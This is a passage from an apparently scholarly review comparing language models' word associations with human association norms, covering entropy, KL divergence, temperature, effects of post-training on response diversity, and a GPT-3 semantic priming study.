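where *I* stands for a path of no steps, from a word to itself. Each row of *G* then shows how strongly one word connects to every other word. After reweighting the rows in the same way as before, the third step takes the cosine between the rows for two words.

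Suppose everyone answers *string* to *violin* and *bow* to *cello*, and everyone answers *music* to both *string* and *bow*. *Violin* and *cello* have no response in common, so a measure that uses only direct responses gives them a relatedness of 0. Let α be 0.5, stop at *music*, and leave out the reweighting for simplicity. The row for *violin* then has 1 for itself, 0.5 for *string* and 0.25 for *music*, and the row for *cello* has 1 for itself, 0.5 for *bow* and 0.25 for *music*. The cosine is 0.25² / (1² + 0.5² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.05, which is above zero because both words lead to *music*.

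Xiao and colleagues calculated these scores from each set of norms and correlated them with people's direct judgements of word pairs in three datasets, MEN, MTurk-771 and SimLex-999.

| Human judgements | Scores from people's associations | From GPT-4o's | From Llama 3.1 70B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEN | .80 | .79 | .77 |
| MTurk-771 | .77 | .77 | .71 |
| SimLex-999 | .66 | .67 | .66 |

GPT-4o's associations did as well as people's on all three collections, and Llama's did as well on SimLex-999. Only the SimLex-999 raters were told to judge similarity and ignore other connections. Raters for the other two collections judged relatedness in general, though Xiao and colleagues describe all three as tests of similarity. The correlations are lower on SimLex-999 for both people and models, as expected, because the measure counts any kind of association.

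This is the models' best result, but the test is lenient because random walks fill gaps in thin data with indirect paths. The SWOW researchers showed this when they compared their norms with an older British collection that has only one response per person. With direct responses alone, correlations with human judgements averaged .64 for SWOW and .46 for the older norms. With random walks they rose to .81 and .73, so the gap shrank from .18 to .08. A model that gives only the most common associations could therefore do nearly as well as people, since those associations are enough to connect most related words.

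### Clustering

Both models' networks had higher clustering coefficients than the human network, by .043 for GPT-4o and .047 for Llama, so a word's neighbours were more likely to be linked to each other in the models' networks.

One plausible reason is that models often answer with synonyms or near-synonyms and rarely change the part of speech, as *The truth is no diaper* (2025) found in a study of associations to emotional words. GPT-4o or Llama might answer *although* with *but*, *however* and *yet*, as in the published example, and then answer *but* with *however* and *yet*. Such answers produce groups in which nearly every word is linked to every other.

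Clustering also depends on the rules for building the network. Xiao and colleagues drew a link for every response, even one that only a single person gave. People give many such responses, which tend to connect words whose other neighbours are unrelated to each other. One such link lowered clustering in the earlier six-word example. The LWOW filters remove these links. Using nearly the same filters, Zhang and Ma found lower clustering for Claude 3.5 Haiku than for people on their morality list. Networks built from lists of animals also show lower clustering in models, so language models' networks are not always more clustered than people's.

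### Entropy and the effective number of responses

**Entropy** measures how widely the responses to a cue are spread. If *p*(*r*) is the share of response *r*, then

H = −Σ *p*(*r*) log₂ *p*(*r*).

Entropy, in bits, is 0 if everyone gives the same response, 1 if people split evenly between two responses, and 2 if they split evenly among four. The **effective number of responses**, 2^H, is the number of equally common responses that would have the same entropy.

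Take an invented example in which 100 people and 100 samples from a model each give one response to *umbrella*.

| Response | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| rain | 50 | 70 |
| wet | 30 | 30 |
| black | 10 | 0 |
| handle | 10 | 0 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.69 | 0.88 |
| Effective number of responses | 3.2 | 1.8 |

People gave four different responses, but the effective number is 3.2 because *black* and *handle* were rare. The gap of 0.80 bits corresponds to a ratio of 2^0.80, or about 1.7.

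In the real data, average entropy was 2.863 bits lower for GPT-4o than for people and 2.913 bits lower for Llama. People's effective number of responses to a typical cue was therefore about seven times that of either model (2^2.863 ≈ 7.3 and 2^2.913 ≈ 7.5).

The three words in each trial have to be different, so even a model that always gave the same three would have an entropy of 1.58 bits, or three effective responses. For models to fall about 2.9 bits below people, people must average at least about 4.5 bits, or 22 effective responses, per cue.

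The true gap is probably somewhat larger. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) explains that entropy calculated directly from a sample is too low on average, because rare responses are often missing from the sample. The simplest correction adds (K − 1) / 2N, where K is the number of possible responses and N is the number collected. Dividing this by 0.693 converts it from natural-logarithm units to bits. An average cue has 86 trials and so up to 258 responses. For a cue with that many responses, the correction adds 0.28 bits if there are 100 possible responses but only 0.03 bits if there are 10. Correcting both figures would therefore widen the gap by about a quarter of a bit.

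By contrast, the difference between the two models is too small to interpret, as Llama's entropy was only 0.05 bits lower than GPT-4o's. If a model gives three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduces entropy from 1.30 to 0.99 bits, about six times the gap between the models. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* reports that the smaller Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.5 different first responses per cue at a temperature of 0.3 and 6.8 at a temperature of 1. At equal temperatures, Llama 3.1 70B might have given more varied answers than GPT-4o.

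### KL divergence and the missing responses

Entropy ignores which words occur. Two sets of responses can have the same entropy and no word in common. **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** compares the responses themselves. If P(*r*) is the share of a response among people and Q(*r*) is its share in the model's answers, then

KL = Σ P(*r*) log ( P(*r*) / Q(*r*) ).

The result is 0 if the shares are identical and grows when the model gives common human responses less often than people do. Xiao and colleagues reported averages of 11.09 for GPT-4o and 12.46 for Llama, and concluded that both models differ substantially from people, GPT-4o less so.

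KL divergence is infinite if a model never gives a response that some person gave, because the formula then divides by zero. Researchers usually replace the zero with an arbitrary small number. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a study of models' preferences, used 0.001. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) used 10⁻⁸. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) used 10⁻¹⁰ when a related measure became infinite.

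In the *umbrella* example, the model never produces *black* or *handle*. *Rain* contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.7) = −0.24, and *wet* contributes 0. If 0.001 replaces the model's zero probabilities, *black* and *handle* each contribute 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.001) = 0.66, so the total is 1.09. Other substitute values give very different totals.

| Substitute for zero | KL divergence with base-2 logarithms | With natural logarithms |
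|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 4.41 | 3.06 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.74 | 3.98 |

The answers are the same in every row, but the largest figure is more than seven times the smallest. Each tenfold reduction in the substitute raises the total by 3.32 bits times the share of human responses that the model never gave. That share is 0.2 here, so the total rises by 0.66 bits.

Xiao and colleagues state neither the substitute value nor the base of the logarithm, but the substitute must have been very small. A cue has at most 100 trials with three responses each, so any word that a model gave has a share of at least 1/300. For such a word, log(P/Q) cannot exceed 8.2 with base-2 logarithms or 5.7 with natural ones. KL divergence is a weighted average of log(P/Q), so averages of 11.09 and 12.46 are possible only if many human responses were missing from the model's responses and the substitute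 gave them much larger values.

The two averages therefore mostly reflect how many human responses the models never gave, multiplied by an unknown factor. They add little to the entropy result, since a model that repeats a few words will miss many human responses. Llama's higher figure could again be due to its lower temperature. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* states that the data are not public, so nobody outside the team can recalculate the figures with another substitute.

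Two groups of people would also fail to produce some of each other's responses, so only the part of a model's KL divergence from humans that exceeds the divergence between human groups would count against the model.

Other measures don't need the substitute. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between shares. For *umbrella* it is (0.2 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2, so a fifth of the model's answers would have to change to match the human shares. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of shares with the average of the two and lies between 0 and 1. For *umbrella* it is 0.11.

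### Differences by education

Xiao and colleagues used the descriptions in the prompts to test whether the models reproduce differences between groups of people. They calculated entropy separately for each level of education. The table shows the differences in bits, and a negative number means the group named first gave less varied answers. Xiao and colleagues did not report GPT-4o's figure for high school against master's degree, but it can be calculated from the other two differences.

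| Comparison | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school minus bachelor's degree | −.311 | −.046 | −.022 |
| High school minus master's degree | −.174 | −.071 | −.017 |
| Bachelor's minus master's degree | .136 | −.025 | .005 |

Among people, those with a bachelor's degree gave the most varied answers, with an effective number of responses 24% higher than that of people with a high school education. For GPT-4o, the difference was 3%. Xiao and colleagues call this effect "slightly smaller" than the human one, but it is about a seventh of the size. None of Llama's differences was statistically reliable. Xiao and colleagues judged the models' patterns for age and sex to be broadly similar to the human ones.

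The differences between the human groups may partly reflect group size. Of the SWOW participants who reported their education, about 44% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 37% had at least a master's, and 19% had neither. Entropy in the human data follows the same order. Small samples lower measured entropy, especially when answers are varied. Six people giving three responses each can produce at most log₂ 18 = 4.2 bits, while 15 people can produce up to log₂ 45 = 5.5 bits. A model that always gives the same three words has an entropy of 1.58 bits at either sample size. Unequal group sizes could therefore create entropy differences among people and almost none in the models, even if education had no effect. Xiao and colleagues mention that some groups had little data but do not describe any correction.

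Many of the prompts probably did not mention education. SWOW began asking about it only in 2013, so the information exists for about 40% of participants, and the published example prompt omits it.

The study suggests that short descriptions may be too weak to change a model's answers. It cites *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024), which found that facts about people, such as age, sex and attitudes, explained at most about 10% of the variation in how they rated texts for qualities such as toxicity or politeness. The study misdescribes this figure, saying that demographic prompting explains less than 10% of the variation in human responses. Hu and Collier found that adding those facts to a prompt improved models' predictions modestly, and helped more on questions where the facts predicted people's answers better.

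If education has little influence on people's associations, a model should show only a weak effect of education too. Before judging the models, researchers need to know how much of the variation in human associations such traits explain.

Comparing the content of answers is a better test than comparing their entropy, because two groups can give equally varied answers made up of entirely different words. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz, 2026) presents a way to do this and demonstrates it on SWOW. The method converts each participant's responses to a cue into an embedding and calculates the distance between every pair of participants. Researchers can then test whether people further apart in age give more different answers. They can also compare a model's distance from people with people's distances from each other, which provides the human baseline that the KL figures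 lack. However, the embeddings come from a language model, so they may favour the kinds of connection that such models learn.

### Prompting or reading the probabilities directly

All these results depend on asking a model for its associations. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, object to this approach in general. A prompt tests whether a model can answer a question about language, rather than measuring the probabilities it uses to produce language. For example, a model might assign *are* a higher probability than *is* after *The keys to the cabinet*, yet give the wrong answer when a prompt quotes the same words and asks which word is most likely to come next.

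Hu and Levy compared direct probabilities with answers to questions in six models, three versions of Google's Flan-T5 and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The tasks were predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two words, and judging grammar in two ways. Direct probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The answers agreed less with the direct probabilities the further the question was from simply continuing the text. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a prompted test does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. The models are now old, and the prompts included no worked examples, which might have helped.

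On this view, the low variety in GPT-4o's and Llama's responses might reflect how they respond to instructions rather than the associations they have learned. Xiao and colleagues accept that prompting may hide some of what a model represents. They tried using probabilities instead, but many of the most probable outputs were word fragments such as *un* and *ther*, because models process text as tokens. Turning these fragments into words would have required further assumptions, so they continued to use prompting.

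When a model splits a word into several tokens, the word's probability is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of each later token, given those before it. If *un* has a probability of 0.02, and *happy* has a probability of 0.3 after *un*, then *unhappy* has a probability of 0.006. Many models mark where a word begins but not where it ends, which complicates the calculation. In an example from *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024), the token *mat* in *I was a mat* could be a whole word or the start of *matron*. That paper and *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) both give corrections.

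Researchers could also calculate the model's probability for each word that people gave, which would keep word fragments out of the comparison. Few of these words may need to be split into several tokens. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024), which compared how models and people complete sentences, found that most human answers were single tokens. KL divergence would no longer need a substitute value, because a model gives every word a nonzero probability. This method would work for Llama, whose full probabilities are available, but not for closed models, whose full probabilities are not.

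Even so, Hu and Levy's objection applies less well to free association than to grammar, because even a direct measurement needs a prompt that sets up the task, much like the instructions human participants receive. Sampling a model's answers many times already estimates its probabilities after that prompt. Direct measurement would add precision, especially for rare responses.

Direct probabilities do not necessarily match people better either. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared how models and people rank possible completions of a sentence. The rankings correlated at .48, but the models consistently ranked the most common human answers too low.

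A third approach is to ask a model to estimate the human figures. *PromptNCE* (2026) told models they were simulating a large free-association study and asked how often people would give a given word as their first response, averaged over all cues. Of the three approaches, this is the most open to Hu and Levy's objection because the question is about human behaviour. A model could have learned the answer from published norms without producing similar associations itself.

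## Whether a model's answers vary like those of a hundred people

When people see the cue *beach*, 47% of them answer *sand* first, and the others give 29 different words between them. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B answered *sand* in all 100 trials. Mistral 7B answered *sand* in 49% of its trials and gave 17 different responses, while Llama 3.1 8B answered *sand* in 31% and gave only four different responses.

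These figures come from *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations*, in which Maria Rodriguez, Marie Candito and Richard Huyghe measured how varied models' associations are and how common those associations are among people. The entropy results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B had already shown low variety, but they covered only one temperature per model. Rodriguez and colleagues ran every model at temperatures of 0.3, 1, 1.5 and 2.

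They drew 500 cues at random from SWOW, kept 490 after cleaning, and prompted each model 100 times per cue at each temperature. The models were Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and an 8-bit version of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, all well behind today's best. They used the prompt Abramski and colleagues wrote for LWOW. Its example answer includes the word *beach*, so this may not be the fairest cue for illustrating the results, but the averages over all 490 cues show the same pattern.

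### Variability and typicality

**Variability** is the number of different first responses that a cue receives. The average was 38.4 for people and, at a temperature of 1, 14.5 for Mistral, 6.8 for Llama and 1.4 for Qwen. Qwen never gave more than four different responses to a cue. The sample of cues appears representative, since the human average for all of SWOW is 38.6.

**Typicality** is how common a model's responses are among people. It starts from **associative strength**, S(*c*, *r*), the share of people who give response *r* first to cue *c*. A strength of 0.2 is high for a cue that divides people and low for one with an obvious answer. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore standardised it, subtracting the average strength of all the different human responses to the cue and dividing by their standard deviation:

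standardised strength = (S(*c*, *r*) − average S) / standard deviation of S.

In the *umbrella* example from the previous section, the four human responses have an average strength of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.166.

| Response to *umbrella* | Associative strength | Standardised strength |
|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.5 | 1.51 |
| wet | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| black | 0.1 | −0.90 |
| handle | 0.1 | −0.90 |
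| any word that nobody gave | 0 | −1.51 |

A model's typicality for a cue is the average standardised strength of its 100 responses, counting repeats. The invented model that answered *rain* 70 times and *wet* 30 times scores 0.7 × 1.51 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 1.15. People score only 0.66, because some of them answered *black* or *handle*. A model that always answered *rain* would get the highest possible score, 1.51.

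A model is therefore most like people when its typicality is close to theirs, not as high as possible. With *beach*, two people picked at random give the same answer less than 30% of the time, while Qwen's answer matches that of 47% of people because it always gives the most common one.

### What temperature changes

| | Temperature | Different first responses per cue | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
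| People | – | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.62 |
| | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| | 1.5 | 24.6 | 0.97 |
| | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.07 |
| | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| | 1.5 | 16.5 | 1.41 |
| | 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.60 |
| | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.52 |
| | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

Higher temperatures made every model's answers more varied and less typical. No setting matched people on both measures. At a temperature of 1, Mistral came close to human typicality but gave fewer than half as many different responses as people did. At a temperature of 2, it came close to human variability, but its typicality fell to 0.63.

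Much of the variety at high temperatures is unlike human variety. Across all 490 cues, Mistral at a temperature of 2 gave 9,749 different words and people gave 9,175, although Mistral gave fewer different words for each cue. People repeated the same words across different cues more often. When Rodriguez and colleagues counted each different response to a cue only once, Mistral's average standardised strength was −0.34, compared with a human average of 0 by definition. Mistral's responses therefore included many words that few or no people gave.

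Temperature hardly affected how much Qwen's responses varied. A temperature of 2 replaces the ratio between two words' probabilities with its square root, so a word that was 10,000 times less probable than *sand* becomes only 100 times less probable. Even at this temperature, Qwen gave fewer than three different responses per cue, which suggests that its first choice was far more probable than the alternatives.

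Part of the difference in variability could also come from a sampling cut-off, if it differed between models. Many programs discard the least probable tokens before sampling, for example by keeping only the most probable tokens that together reach 90% probability. With that cut-off, the program picks *sand* every time if *sand* alone has a probability of 92%. Rodriguez and colleagues do not report whether they used a cut-off.

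### Word frequency and concreteness

Models and people respond similarly to how common and how concrete a cue word is. Rodriguez and colleagues divided each response's frequency in Wikipedia by the cue's frequency. They did the same for concreteness, using human ratings from 1 to 5. The table gives typical ratios at a temperature of 1, with the frequency figures converted from the paper's logarithms.

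| | People | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response frequency / cue frequency | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Response concreteness / cue concreteness | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.05 |

In all four datasets, rare cues tended to elicit words more common than themselves, and very common cues elicited less common words. Abstract cues elicited more concrete words. Temperature made little difference to either pattern. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the models have internalised some of the mechanisms behind human associations.

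The patterns are weaker evidence than they seem, because dividing by the cue's own value would produce them even if responses were unrelated to the cue. If every response occurred 100 times per million words, a cue that occurs 10 times per million would have a ratio of 10, and a cue that occurs 1,000 times per million would have a ratio of 0.1. The frequencies of cues and responses were almost unrelated, with a correlation of .16. The correlation for concreteness was .50, so concrete cues do tend to elicit concrete responses.

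The differences in word frequency are also hard to interpret. Qwen's responses were typically 4.7 times as common as the cue, while people's were about as common as the cue. But the analysis counts each different response once, so a word that one person gave counts as much as a word that 47 people gave. The human figure therefore includes thousands of rare words that only one participant gave, and Qwen's preference for common words may be just another effect of its low variability.

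Rodriguez and colleagues cite a 2024 study by the LWOW team in which people gave fewer different responses to concrete cues than to abstract ones, while models did not.

### Whether Qwen resembles one typical person

Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that Qwen behaves like a single "prototypical" person who always gives the most common answer, while Mistral and Llama behave more like a group of individuals, with some odd answers. They think model size is a likely reason, since Qwen has 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the others have 7 and 8 billion.

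The description fits *beach* well but not every cue. Someone who always gave the most common human answer would have positive typicality for every cue, unless all answers were equally common. Qwen's typicality was at least 4.5 for a quarter of the cues but negative for some others, so for those it mostly repeated a word that few or no people gave. Its typicality also varied much more across cues than people's did, with a standard deviation of 2.03 compared with 0.60.

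A real person is also unlikely to be as typical as Qwen. A randomly chosen participant scores 1.67 on average, far below Qwen's 2.56. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the prototypical speaker is an abstraction.

### Size, model family and compression

Three models are too few to show that size causes low variability, especially since different companies trained them on different data and with different methods. Only Qwen was quantised, meaning that its parameters were rounded to save memory.

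A larger set of models shows no effect of size. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) collected associations to 5,000 nouns from eight instruction-tuned models. Each model gave five words per trial in 126 trials per noun, at a temperature of 0.7.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Different responses per cue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 | 18.4 |
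| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 7 | 19.8 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 10 | 19.8 |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 20.3 |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 25.6 |
| Rnj-1 | 8 | 31.9 |

The correlation between model size and variability in this table is −.06, effectively zero. The least varied model has 9 billion parameters, and the most varied has 8 billion. No model in the table is as large as Qwen 2.5 32B, so size could still have an effect that appears only in larger models.

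Llama 3.1 8B gave more varied responses than Mistral 7B in the table and in LWOW, but less varied ones in the study by Rodriguez and colleagues. The studies used different prompts or settings, counted different numbers of responses per trial, and did not all use the same version of Mistral. Rodriguez and colleagues asked for LWOW's temperature but did not receive it, and their own trial runs suggested it was not 1. A ranking of models by variability may therefore not hold in other studies.

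LWOW used quantised versions of Mistral and Llama, and before filtering, the Llama responses were nearly as varied as human ones. Quantisation alone therefore does not make a model's answers repetitive, although its effect on Qwen is unknown.

Typicality may need a different explanation from variability. At a temperature of 2, Qwen gave about as many different responses as Mistral did at 0.3, yet its typicality was 2.47 against Mistral's 1.62. This difference could be due to size or model family. *From Word to World* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen 2.5 7B, which are almost the same size. It ranked possible responses to SWOW cues by each model's probabilities, then scored how many of the human responses were near the top, giving more weight to common ones. For American participants, Qwen scored higher on the top three words (15.2 against 12.4), and Llama scored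 higher on the top 20 (42.5 against 35.9). Qwen models may be better at finding the most common human answers and worse at finding the rest.

### The effect of training after pretraining

Rodriguez and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their study cannot show the effect of tuning. Other researchers have compared versions of the same model before and after tuning, which holds size and family constant. In these comparisons, tuning usually reduces the variety of answers.

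In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed one base model, Olmo 3 7B, through several kinds of further training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics and stories, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

- In the version trained to reason step by step, learning from example answers removed 62% of the base model's variety. The finished model kept 38%.
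- In the version trained to answer directly, the examples removed 38%, and training on pairs of better and worse answers removed another 23%. The finished model kept 34%.
- Versions that skipped both stages and learned only by reinforcement, which rewards good answers, kept 93% on average.

The result shows that training can remove about two-thirds of the variety in a model's answers without changing its size, although none of the tasks was free association. The choice of training examples seems to matter too. The reasoning version learned from the answers of only two other models, which may be why it lost so much variety at that stage.

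Tuning could also explain why temperature hardly affected Qwen's answers. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) calculated how many plausible next tokens a model has on average. Tuning reduced this number by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer, which makes up most of a one-word association. Across Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, tuning affected the number more than model size did.

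Size may still play some part. When Yang and colleagues used looser sampling settings, accuracy on science questions fell by 3% for the tuned Llama 3 70B, 20% for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 31% for the 8B base model. The drop may have been smallest for the 70B model partly because it gave the right answers higher probability.

The missing associations may still exist in a tuned model. When Yang and colleagues inserted occasional words from a small tuned model into a large base model's answers, the base model's choices narrowed too. They think tuning mostly steers a model towards narrow continuations it had already learned. That would support Hu and Levy's point that a model's answers to prompts can reveal less than it has learned.

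Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, came closer to free association by asking which colour people and models associate with each of 199 words. The participants had answered twice for every word, so the researchers could separate variation within a person from variation between people. A person's two choices were usually closer to each other than to other people's, so some of the variety in human colour associations reflects lasting differences between individuals.

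Murthy and colleagues tried to imitate a group of people by raising a model's temperature or putting different text before the question. No model's answers came close to varying as much as those of different people. Models trained on preferences between answers usually varied no more than similar models without that training, and often varied less. Descriptions of people increased variety less than unrelated or scrambled sentences did, which suggests that the descriptions Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B added little. All of Murthy and colleagues' models had 7 billion parameters, and most of the comparisons were between two tuned versions, not between a tuned model and its base.

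Tuning may also change a model's most likely answer. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested base and tuned models in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using a collection of psychology experiments, including free association, with 208,021 participants. The base models nearly always predicted people's responses better, and experiments on language showed some of the largest gaps. The tuned models' top choice also matched people's less often, which would not happen if tuning only made models more certain. However, the average effect was small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation for instruction tuning, and smaller still for Qwen 2.5.

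Further training can also increase variety. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that training a model on human responses brought the variation in its answers closer to human levels in all four evaluations, while changing the prompt had smaller or less consistent effects. Low variability is therefore at least partly a result of how developers train language models, not a fixed property of them. To find out how much of the low variability in free association comes from training, researchers would need to give SWOW cues to the base and tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 32B with identical sampling settings.

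### Variety outside words

Models' answers can also vary less than people's when the cues are images instead of words. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked people, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B what abstract paintings and inkblots brought to mind. Both models gave less varied answers than people at all four temperatures tested, from 0.3 to 1.

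Zhao and colleagues also asked a language model to guess from a person's associations which of two groups the person belonged to, such as Republicans or Democrats. It was right between 46% and 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. For these images, at least, most of the variety among people lay within groups defined by traits such as age or education. Even a model that reproduced every difference between groups perfectly would therefore miss most of that variety.

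### How much people agree with each other

Models fail to reproduce some associations that are particular to one person. In *The truth is no diaper*, Špela Vintar and Jan Jona Javoršek compared the Slovene associations that people and models gave for 40 emotional words, 20 positive and 20 negative. One participant answered *resnica* (truth) with *ni plenica* (is no diaper), which rhymes in Slovene. Another answered *death* with *why are bananas yellow*. The models rarely gave answers like these.

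Vintar and Javoršek asked three models what each word reminded them of and requested three associations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet shared 23.3% of its responses with people, Llama 3.3 70B 18.3%, and GaMS-9B, a model with extra training in Slovene, 14.2%. These are 28, 22 and 17 words out of 120, so Claude's lead over Llama is six words. Claude was presumably the largest of the three, but Anthropic has not published its size.

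The models' answers were also more emotionally one-sided. On a scale from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), people's responses to the negative words averaged 0.37, compared with 0.29 for Claude and Llama and 0.25 for GaMS. For the positive words, people averaged 0.73, Claude and Llama 0.78, and GaMS 0.71. Vintar and Javoršek suggest that the models differed partly because they almost never answered a word with its opposite, which usually has the opposite emotional tone, whereas people often do.

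Vintar and Javoršek say that the overlap between people typically does not exceed 40%, so Claude's overlap of 23% is more than half of the most one could expect. They give no source or calculation for the 40%, though, and as with the LWOW overlaps, the figure does not carry over to studies with a different design.

A rough calculation from the averages that Rodriguez and colleagues report suggests that, for a cue with 38 different human responses and a typicality of 1.67, two people would give the same first response about 10% of the time. This is the human level of agreement. By the same calculation, at a temperature of 1, a response from Mistral would match a person's about 9% of the time, and one from Qwen about 14%. Mistral is therefore almost at the human level and Qwen is above it, although neither model's responses are nearly as varied as people's. Researchers could calculate the human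 level exactly for any measure by splitting SWOW's 100 participants per cue into two groups of 50 and comparing the two groups. They could then compare each group with 50 samples from a model.

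## Priming in GPT-3: similarity of meaning against relatedness

People recognise a word faster after a related one. A language model has no comparable reaction time, because it runs about the same number of calculations for every token, expected or not. The LWOW researchers instead simulated priming in networks built from models' answers. Two years earlier, Digutsch and Kosinski (2023), in *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3*, had compared the embeddings of pairs of words. They concluded that similarity of meaning matters more in GPT-3's lexicon than in people's, and that association matters less. Their results support the claim about GPT-3 for the embeddings they used, but their human scores are too flawed to support the comparison with people.

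### From response times to cosines

The human data came from *The semantic priming project*, which also supplied the response times for the LWOW priming test. Digutsch and Kosinski used 6,646 of its lexical decision items. They removed errors and response times more than three standard deviations from a participant's average. They then standardised the times for each participant and averaged them for each pair of words, counting a fast response as high activation.

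For the model, they used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, released in 2022 and since superseded. They describe it as a GPT-3 engine, but it does not write text. It converts a word or passage into an embedding of 1,536 numbers. The "semantic activation" between a prime *a* and a target *b* was the cosine of their embeddings,

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / ( √Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*² ),

where *i* runs over the 1,536 numbers. The result was 0.35 for *lime* and *lemon* and −0.03 for *tourist* and *lemon*. Finally, the researchers rescaled the human scores and the cosines separately, so that each set had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

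Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so *lime* activates *lemon* exactly as much as *lemon* activates *lime*. This measure therefore cannot reproduce priming that is stronger in one direction than in the other.

### Three kinds of prime

The first analysis compared three conditions.

| Condition | Prime for *lemon* | Relation to the target |
|---|---|---|
| First associate | lime | *Lemon* is the most common response to the prime |
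| Other associate | sour | *Lemon* is a less common response to the prime |
| Unrelated | tourist | Neither word occurs as a response to the other |

For both people and GPT-3, activation was highest after first associates, lower after other associates and lowest after unrelated words. The type of prime explained 29.2% of the variation in GPT-3's scores but only 3.1% in people's. Digutsch and Kosinski attribute the gap to noise in the human data, since people get tired and distracted and response times measure activation only indirectly.

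The gap also arises because some targets are harder to recognise than others, whatever comes before them, which adds to the variation in the human scores. The condition would explain a small share of that variation even if priming were strong. The two percentages are therefore not evidence that relatedness has a larger effect in GPT-3 than in people.

### Synonyms against phrases

The second analysis sorted the pairs into 12 types. These are GPT-3's highest and lowest average scores, as percentiles.

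| Type of pair | GPT-3 percentile |
|---|---|
| Script (words from the same situation) | 68 |
| Antonyms | 68 |
| Same category | 63 |
| Synonyms | 62 |
| Backward phrase (the target comes first in the phrase) | 30 |
| Forward phrase (the prime comes first, as in *mountain top*) | 29 |
| Action | 28 |

People's scores differed much less between types of word pair. Digutsch and Kosinski reasoned that antonyms, synonyms and members of a category share many features but seldom occur together in text, while the words in a phrase occur together but share little meaning. They concluded that similarity of meaning drives GPT-3's activation more than association does.

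Nearly all the type labels came from the priming database, and the researchers added a few that were missing. The types were not derived from text vectors, so the result avoids the circularity of using one model's cosines to define the similar pairs and another model's cosines to confirm them.

But the labels separate similarity from association only roughly. Script pairs share the top score, although words from the same situation, such as *restaurant* and *waiter*, are related but not similar. *Pro* and *con* count as antonyms, but they often occur together in a stock phrase. All the related pairs came from free association norms, so even the synonyms are associated.

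"Association" also means different things in the two analyses. In the first, it is how often people give the target as a response to the prime, and stronger associates did have higher cosines. In the second, it is whether two words form a phrase. To show which factor predicts activation better, the researchers would have needed to measure both for every pair and include them in a single analysis. *A neurocognitive interactive activation model of semantic priming in lexical decisions* makes a related distinction, using text statistics to separate how strongly two words are associated from how many associates they share.

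### Slow words and weak priming

In the third analysis, Digutsch and Kosinski looked for the individual pairs on which people and GPT-3 differed most. The table gives seven of the 20 pairs they list, with scores in standard deviations from the mean.

| Prime and target | Type | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| introvert–extrovert | Antonym | −3.06 | 3.81 |
| England–Britain | Synonym | −2.94 | 2.99 |
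| clumsy–klutz | Synonym | −5.65 | 0.45 |
| trait–characteristic | Synonym | −5.52 | −0.12 |
| mountain–top | Forward phrase | 1.84 | −0.98 |
| real–people | Forward phrase | 1.35 | −1.26 |
| brake–go | Antonym | 1.40 | −1.32 |

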